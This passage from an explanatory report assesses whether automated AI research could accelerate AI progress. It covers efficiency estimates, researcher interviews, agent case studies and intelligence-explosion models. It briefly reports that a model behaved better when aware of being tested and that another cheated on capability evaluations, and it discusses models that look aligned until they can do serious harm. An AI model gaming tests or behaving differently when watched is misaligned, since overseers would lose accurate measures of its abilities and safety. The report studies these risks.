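| From LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 11.7 |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings, and both matter more at larger scale. The total is still a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000 that the researchers set out to explain. Better data, other innovations or errors in the curves could explain the difference.

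The main weakness of this estimate is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions depend on extending the curves by about five powers of ten. Epoch AI quotes a gain of more than 20,000 times at 10²³ operations, apparently from an earlier version of the study, which shows how much such estimates can change. The ranking of the changes is more robust than the total gain. When the researchers varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. Better settings might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, because people have tuned Transformers for years and spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs.

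If the finding is right, measured efficiency can grow quickly even when nobody discovers a new algorithm. The computation used for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and each increase enlarges the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. As these models get larger, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who sees only the 63% figure may conclude that researchers keep finding better algorithms, when they are only using an old one with more hardware.

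### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may be the other large source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared better data with better training methods directly. Their comparison was small in scale and covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest text did, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest recipe did.

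As with Gundlach's components, the gains overlap. Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but using the newest text and recipe together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

This partly supports the assumption. Patel and Han relay a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. But small experiments may mislead here too. A small model benefits from strict filtering because it has little capacity, while a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. That works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

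Patel and Han also warn against dismissing the changes to the recipe, many of which stop large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These changes add almost nothing to efficiency as measured in small models, but larger models could not have been trained without them. Anthropic argues that most progress consists of scaling up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That work may be essential and easy to automate even if it, too, adds little to measured efficiency.

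### What a search on small models can miss

Suppose a new method breaks even with the old one at 10¹⁸ operations and its advantage grows with the exponent of 0.25 used earlier. At 10²² operations it is ten times as efficient. At 10¹⁶ it needs about three times as much computation as the old method, so a search that tests candidates at that size will reject it. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such algorithms may exist, but nobody knows how common they are.

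The modern Transformer already beat the LSTM in the smallest experiments, so a search on small models would probably have kept it while greatly underestimating its value. The division of computation between model size and data is a more worrying case. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that gave too little to data, an error that later researchers traced partly to the small size of the experiments. Within the range that Kaplan's team tested, the old rule and its 2022 replacement, known as Chinchilla, perform about equally well, so a search in that range would have given almost no reason to prefer the better one.

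Errors in the other direction are also common. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Muon's shrinking lead over AdamW is a mild example.

An automated search can reduce the problem by testing each candidate at several sizes and comparing slopes instead of single scores. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope with models of fewer than 30 million weights. However, each size needs its own tuning, so every candidate takes many training runs instead of one. Small errors in a slope also grow with scale. If the estimated exponent is off by 0.05, the predicted advantage is off by a factor of two after a millionfold increase in computation, a larger factor than most of the individual changes in Gundlach's experiments contributed.

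## Research whose results cannot be scored cheaply

In every search described so far, people chose the score before the search began. The sufficiency claim is that a laboratory with a good score and a good way to optimise it has done most of its research. Whether that is true depends on what else researchers do, so several groups have asked researchers what their work involves.

### How researchers divide their work

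Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. They described their work as a loop of forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. Owen used their answers to judge how easily AI could take over each part.

| Part of the work | Example | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
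| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into a plan for an experiment | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing a first working version | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making existing code use less memory | Unclear |
| Debugging | Finding the cause of an error | Easier |
| Organising large training runs | Allocating chips to jobs | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Noticing that a run has gone wrong | Easier |
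| Analysing results | Deciding whether a result supports the hypothesis | Harder |

Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, although these seem to take little time. Engineering and debugging take far more time. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about its pace. Two expected agents to write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions within that period. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. One considered a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

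By mid-2026, agents could do all the engineering on at least some research projects, so even the two optimists were, if anything, too cautious about the pace. The division between easier and harder parts has proved more accurate.

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), some participants raised doubts about interpreting results when an agent has done the engineering. One asked how to interpret an agent's report that a new network design had failed, since either the design or the agent's code could be at fault. Another thought that writing your own code is part of good research, because the decisions you make along the way help explain a strange result later.

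A third participant expected agents to have trouble with open-ended goals, such as raising a model's score from 75% to 80% by any means they could find. That expectation has held up poorly, because the goal is a single number and agents have since become good at improving such numbers.

### Small experiments in place of large ones

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, while its computation grew only at the usual rate.

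The table gives the researchers' guesses. The middle columns show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go. The last column is converted from their answers about how long several years of normal progress would take.

| Researcher | Smaller experiments wherever possible | Better-designed experiments | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% faster | 15% faster | 1.5–3 times |
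| 2 | more than from removing all bugs (1.5–2 times) | less than from removing all bugs | about 3 times |
| 3 | 10 times | 2–4 times | 20 times |
| 4 | "massively" faster | 2–5 times | 2.5–10 times |
| 5 | 15–20% faster | 10–15% faster | 3–10 times |

Most of these people, who had worked on leading models, named the time and computation that experiments take as the main constraint. Their guesses about the gain from smaller experiments range from almost none to tenfold, so they disagreed about how often a small experiment can replace a large one.

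The case for small experiments is that coding time limits them more than computation does, so fast automated coders could run many more. One researcher replied that this has limited value if the results do not carry over to larger models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A search limited to models the size of GPT-2 could therefore have rejected it.

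The researchers also disagreed about how much it helps to choose experiments well. One argued that many people already choose very well, and that noise in experimental results limits how much better anybody could do. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If one experiment in a hundred produced half of all progress, someone who could recognise it beforehand would get half the progress from 1% of the runs. A remark about searches for new network designs supports this second view. The researcher who made it said that AI systems would have better intuition than the older search programs, but that the substantial speed-ups would probably come once they matched people at setting priorities and planning research.

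Forethought found its five interviewees through existing contacts and thinks they mostly represent researchers who expect fast progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. Their sample is larger and more recent than Forethought's, but they asked more about risks than about research tasks. Seventeen interviewees described a path on which AI first helps with programming and gradually becomes able to do research on its own. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D", which comes close to the sufficiency claim.

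Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. This may be because company researchers know more about unreleased systems, or because optimists are more likely to join such companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited partly at workshops on topics such as self-improving models, so their sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously.

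### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research questions. They took the central question from each of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which the original authors graded as they would a conference submission. Because the findings were not public, the agents could not recall them or look them up.

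One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives an unfamiliar kind of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Yet the authors gave the agents' papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

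Both agents began with sensible hypotheses that resembled the authors' own first ideas, but gave up on them after quick tests with small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

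The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The main reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a better experiment, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The reviews gave them a rough score, but small edits to the paper could not raise it much because the research itself was flawed. Searching close to the best candidate, which works well for tuning a training method, was therefore of little use.

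Two rejections say little about how often such agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that was the true rate, and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. (The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.)

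The logs are better evidence than the grades, because they show similar mistakes in both projects. Kirgis and colleagues also reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. It found more realistic data, but its experiments were again too small to answer the question. It used up its model budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses.

There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to write a paper even if they had nothing to report. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. Stronger models have also come out since.

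The biggest uncertainty is how much of the work on leading models depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. Kirgis and colleagues write that they do not know. If nearly all of it consists of improving scores, the sufficiency claim could be roughly true for the work that makes AI systems more capable, even if agents failed every test like this one.

### Research taste

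Researchers often use the word "taste" for skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. People who doubt the sufficiency claim argue that once optimisation becomes easy, the hard part will be choosing what to optimise, which requires taste.

Research taste is hard to train because it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, a forum post, makes this point and adds that there are few useful results. An agent that learns from half-hour training runs can get about 17,500 results a year from a single chip. If it takes six months to find out whether a research direction was good, an agent following one direction at a time gets two results a year. Running many projects at once would give more results, but each project uses computation and somebody has to judge its outcome.

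The post still predicts large gains from automating the rest. Checking code for bugs, watching experiments and spotting odd data take up researchers' time, and it is fairly clear how to train a model to do these tasks. People with good taste would then see the results of their choices sooner. On this view, research could speed up a great deal even if the sufficiency claim is false.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure taste directly. They gave language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people in those areas published between January and August 2026.

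A language model summarised each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A heading in a human paper counts as matched if at least one of the five most similar proposals agrees with it. Rare matches count for more, because almost any two papers in a field might share a type of contribution. The weight of a heading is

w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper on that heading. If half of them do, the weight is 1; if only one in sixteen does, it is 4. A paper's score is the weight of its matched headings divided by the total weight.

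The human papers scored only 10.5% to 13.9% when compared with one another, depending on the area. The models' proposals reached about 18% of that level on average, and 26% for the literature they cited. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals still left the models far below the human papers' level.

Agreement with what people did next is a questionable measure of taste, since a good idea could be one nobody else has had. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review the models' proposals and human papers without knowing which was which. The experts rated the models' proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and gave the worst ratings to those that matched no human paper. So most of the unusual proposals were probably just weaker.

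The measure can still give odd results. In machine-learning systems, one set of proposals from Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, scored 5.95%, while the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never scored above 2.32%. Llama's proposals were more varied, which makes a match more likely. Several of the models tested were the small, fast versions in their model families, so the leading models may do better.

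The models matched people's problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans. The agents in the two case studies similarly started from reasonable hypotheses but failed to turn them into good experiments. Picking a promising topic may therefore be an easier part of taste than deciding, throughout a project, what to try next and when to give up.

### Experiment, proof and argument

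In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can check it. Some research improves a number, such as a model's prediction error. In what he calls normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but they can settle many disagreements with further experiments or formal proofs. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs help little, and people can only think about a claim and argue over it. His main examples are philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debates.

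Carlsmith classifies research by how its results can be checked, not by the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he does not count it as conceptual research because people could check it with mathematics and observation.

He regards parts of capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, as normal science because they need interpretation and judgement about priorities as well as measurable improvement. He thinks much alignment research is similar. But some alignment questions are conceptual, such as which kinds of failure to expect from systems that do not exist yet, or whether a whole safety plan is coherent. He worries most about automating work on these questions because people have a poor record of agreeing on them.

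A critic objected that normal science also depends on insights that experiments do not supply. The critic had found two published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical messenger, about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. Somebody has to suspect that one of them measures something other than reabsorption. Carlsmith agreed that science needs such insights, but answered that people can plausibly test them once an AI system has proposed them. The critic replied that if the system instead reports that a paper is missing nothing important, nobody can verify that.

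### Capability research and alignment research

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research, because capability gains are easier to score. Tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning have known answers. Alignment researchers want systems that do not deceive people, seek power or resist correction, and these properties are hard to define, let alone score.

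A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity detected awareness of being tested in 29% of transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, bad behaviour rose modestly. A score based on the model's ordinary behaviour in tests would therefore have somewhat overstated its alignment.

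Lermen overstates the contrast. He writes that models cannot fake high performance on capability tests, but cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol was enough to change METR's estimate of its abilities more than twentyfold. Some alignment research also has usable scores. Lermen mentions SAEBench, a benchmark for tools that help people interpret a model's internal activity. The agents in Anthropic's study of ten bad behaviours also found methods that worked on hidden tests.

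Alignment research still differs from code optimisation in what happens when a score is wrong. If a method for improving code scores well without making the code better, the code fails in use and somebody notices. An alignment method that scores well without aligning the model could produce one that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm. By then it may be too late to correct the score and try again.

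### Can people build the missing scores?

One reply is that models can learn research taste from the record of good and bad taste in past research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learns from citations to choose the better of two papers. Its judgements are then used to train a second model to propose ideas. These ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than those of the comparison models.

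This gives a verdict in seconds instead of years. However, citations partly reflect fashion, and the record covers only ideas that somebody tried and published. High ratings also don't guarantee good results. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experts rated models' ideas more highly, but the advantage narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out.

Another reply is that people can start with a poor score and improve it in stages. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress if agents trained against its verdicts. Their main reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but a program that rejected all papers would have looked just as accurate. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and an agent optimising that tool's verdict could have stopped at those drafts. Somebody would first have to test the reviewers on both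 good and bad papers and correct their mistakes, then repeat this as the agents found new ways to exploit them.

Carlsmith suggests a way to extend this to questions that people cannot check. Researchers could train a system on easy problems and test whether it also performs well on harder ones that they can still check. If it does, that is some evidence that it will perform well on problems they cannot check. But a system that had learned to give answers that merely look right to people could pass both stages and then fail on the uncheckable problems.

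Capability researchers may not need a separate score for every goal, because broad measures have worked well. Lowering the error in predicting text improved translation, programming and question answering together, without anyone first defining success at each one. People did have to choose that objective, but only once. This is the best argument that sufficiency could nearly hold for capability research, even if it fails for alignment.

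When prediction error stops being informative, a company can judge its models by revenue, which eventually reflects how useful they are to customers, including for tasks that nobody thought to test. But revenue is a slow and noisy guide to research. If a model sells badly, the company can't tell from revenue which of the thousands of decisions behind the model was the mistake.

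## How the assumption changes estimates of the difficulty

People who forecast automated AI research seldom mention the assumption, but several inputs to their forecasts depend on it. They have to judge how much research consists of improving scores, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and how much computation it takes to test them. Someone who expects search to find an efficient algorithm for any objective will be optimistic about all three.

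### What a system would have to do

If the assumption holds, a system could automate most AI research by turning research goals into scores and searching for solutions that score well. The system would also need research taste if the sufficiency claim fails.

Amdahl's law gives an idea of how much this matters. Here p is the share of research time spent on scorable research, and s is the factor by which automation speeds that research up. The table gives the overall speed-up for made-up values of p and s.

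| Scorable share p | s = 3 | s = 100 | No limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 2.5 times | 9 times | 10 times |

Sufficiency is a claim about p, while discovery and transfer mostly affect s. Even a perfect search method would make little difference if only 30% of research is scorable, but the quality of the search matters a lot if 90% is.

Amdahl's law counts time and ignores quality. A laboratory that finishes a badly chosen project nine times sooner still has a badly chosen project.

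It also treats p as fixed, and experts disagree about how p will change. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop whose participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the faster research helps it take over the rest. With s = 100, raising p from 90% to 99% raises the speed-up from about 9 to about 50. In another picture, p stops rising because some work, such as coming up with new research programmes, is hard to automate. In a third, which the report calls the "expanding pie", AI takes over the existing tasks but people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution, so p never gets close to 100%.

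Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to estimate how fast AI is taking over research work. The estimate assumes that an AI system can do every research task that takes a person up to a certain amount of time, and none that take longer. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons for that limit, and uses the 96 tasks METR measures them with to guess how research work is spread across short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Three doublings would take about 13 months at the rate METR measured from 2023 to 2025, and would leave about 6% (0.4³) of today's human-only work.

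That calculation comes close to assuming sufficiency. METR can only use tasks it can score, and Toner and colleagues point out that AI evaluations contain far too few "messy" tasks, which have vague goals or results that are hard to measure. If messy work makes up a fifth of research and AI makes no progress on it, p cannot exceed 80%, however long the time horizon gets, and research can go at most five times as fast.

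### How quickly improvements get harder to find

Amdahl's law describes a single gain in speed. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the idea in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. In that case, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress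 speeds up.

In general, one doubling of efficiency requires 1/r doublings of cumulative effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If research speed rises in step with efficiency, the work also goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The next table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes a month and that r never changes.

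| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

When r is above 1, the times add up to a finite total. For r = 1.2, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.89), or about nine months, by which time efficiency would be infinite. Efficiency can't become infinite, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches the limits of fixed hardware. They see no good reason to think that those limits are only slightly above the level of the first AI systems able to do all AI research.

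The assumption affects forecasts most through the value of r. Holding r at 1.2 for ten doublings means assuming that algorithms a thousand times as efficient exist, and that automated researchers will keep finding them without diminishing returns getting any steeper. Anyone who believes that search always finds an efficient algorithm is in effect assuming that r stays high.

Progress can be rapid at first even if r is low. With r = 0.7, the first five doublings take 300 days and make AI software about 30 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson think this gain may be roughly comparable to the current yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems, part of which comes from more and better hardware.

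### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson and Tadepalli collected most of the published estimates, many of which come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| AI at a fixed level of performance (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
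| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Computer vision (several estimates) | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem | 3.5 | not given |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | not given |

Research effort is hard to measure. One estimate for computer vision uses the number of people who published papers in the field, which ignores changes in their skill. The estimate for algorithms in general is rougher. It compares a 28% yearly gain in efficiency with 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

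Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently people can train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. Tadepalli gives most weight to running costs, using the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. That evidence covers only a few openly available models over about a year and a half, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates based on training.

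A more serious problem is that hardware grew throughout the periods that these estimates cover. More computation let researchers run more experiments and find the easy improvements at each new scale. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is 1 to 4 once they allow for improvements made after training and for new capabilities. They lower it to 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed. In the earlier illustration, the same thousandfold gain would take 85 years at r = 0.5 and 3.3 months at r = 2.

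Estimates of r depend on how fast algorithms have improved in the past, which is disputed. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If efficiency triples each year, r is ln 3 / ln 2.4, or about 1.3. If it grows tenfold, r is about 2.6. One of the four figures that Tadepalli combines comes from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, about 9% a year. Used alone, it would make r about 0.1. So if past gains came mostly from running a few old ideas on more hardware, they are poor evidence that automated researchers would find many new ideas on the hardware they already have.

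### Two attempts to say whether progress would sustain itself

Standard models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the alternative model, efficiency must grow fast enough to supply more AI labour, and AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they do not delay the research. Progress accelerates on fixed hardware only if the returns are above 1 on both.

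Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over tasks. In a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs, both were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs came from noisy historical data. The growth rate of efficiency affected the results most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

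The high figure for taking over tasks relies on the calculation from METR's time horizons, so it could be much too high if a large part of research is messy work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead follow one improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

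(returns to research effort) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses many benchmarks to put models on one scale. A model gains about 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. They set the returns to research inputs at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point of capability must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, about 0.6 of what is required. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

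A different estimate of efficiency growth could easily reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, and everything else the same, the returns would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough.

### When only some algorithms improve

These calculations use one number for the efficiency of all AI software, but a search may be much better at improving some algorithms than others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely and would produce "growth spurts" that later stall.

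They give the example of two processes that a system needs and whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose each process uses half of the computation at first, and AI makes the second 100 times as efficient but cannot improve the first. As Amdahl's law suggests, the whole system is then only about twice as efficient, and further improvements to the second process add almost nothing. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, which cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%, is a small example.

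The process being optimised can also limit the gains. If a kernel already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no algorithm can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and to help less with new network designs.

A forecaster who measured r during such a spurt would get a high value and might project it far into the future. If the assumption held, spurts would not stall for lack of discoveries, because search would also find an efficient algorithm for the lagging process.

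### Compute bottlenecks

Automated researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Economists model the trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is computation for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight on computation. The exponent ρ describes how easily labour can replace computation. When ρ is close to 1, a laboratory can make up for missing chips with more thinking. When ρ is far below zero, it needs the two in nearly fixed proportions. (Economists more often quote the elasticity itself, σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.)

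Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and Y all start at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output cannot rise above (1/2)^(1/ρ), however many AI researchers the laboratory runs.

| ρ | σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 times | no limit |
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
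| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

So a compute bottleneck can prevent runaway progress and still leave room for research to go four times as fast as it does now.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The more easily a company can replace people with chips, the more it will shift towards chips when wages rise relative to the price of computation, so the size of the shift gives σ.

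Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. In the version that counted raw computation, σ was 2.58, so labour replaces computation easily. In the version that counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its leading models, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

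The two results conflict because a unit of computation has become much cheaper while a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive. Companies have spent a growing share of their money on computation. If the price is measured per unit, this suggests that computation can replace the alternative, since companies bought more of it as it got cheaper. If the price is measured per near-frontier experiment, the same spending suggests that companies can't do without computation, since its share grew even as the price rose.

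The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computation and final training runs used 10%, though the two estimates may cover different things. A constant error would have little effect on the results, but if the true ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong.

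If σ is above 1, whether progress explodes depends on r, as in Eth and Davidson's model. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. This is true if the experiments stay the same size. But if the laboratory uses the better algorithms to train more capable models, and useful experiments must grow with those models, the number of experiments does not increase. Whitfill and Wu include this effect in their second version, and Eth and Davidson accept that researchers may learn little from experiments with GPT-3-sized systems once the leading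 system is far larger.

They also argue that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computation. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting which of two new methods will perform better at that size, and the rankings of optimisers have changed with scale. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't affect whether progress explodes, because today's researchers have that ability too. AI researchers would have to become steadily better at extrapolating. If they learned to get the same information from a tenth of the computation, K would in effect rise tenfold, and the limits in the table would rise from 4 and 1.4 to 40 and 14.

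This part of the dispute is about whether small proxy tasks predict results at full scale. People who expect them to should give more weight to the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model than to the second, and people who don't should do the reverse.

AI researchers could also waste less computation by finding bugs before experiments start, stopping experiments as soon as the result is clear, and thinking harder about which ones to run. Eth and Davidson suggest that research might shift towards methods that need little computation, such as better prompts and software around a finished model. Each of these changes would raise r on fixed hardware, but nobody has measured by how much.

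Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for training runs to finish. Eth and Davidson answer that runs can get shorter as training becomes more efficient. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 2 / (1 − 0.9), or 20, months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. The laboratory would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs instead of improving models. Davidson estimates that the need to retrain would multiply the time from the first fully automated research to superhuman AI by between one and three.

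Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on bottlenecks inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both.

### A toy model in which better searchers search better

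The models of returns and bottlenecks use smooth curves and leave out the search for optimisation algorithms. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, simulates that search. niplav argues that a more capable system can search the space of algorithms better, so it may find a better algorithm, adopt it and then search better still.

The space of algorithms is a grid with between one and eight dimensions and up to 43 million points. Each point stands for an algorithm, and the number at that point is how capable the algorithm is. The system starts at a random point and repeats these steps:

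1. Its resources grow by 0.1%.
2. Its capability becomes the number at its current point multiplied by its resources.
3. It moves to a neighbouring point if that point is better.
4. It examines every point in a box around its position and moves to the best one.

In n dimensions, each side of the box is about 2 × capability^(2/n) points long, so doubling a system's capability lets it examine about four times as many points.

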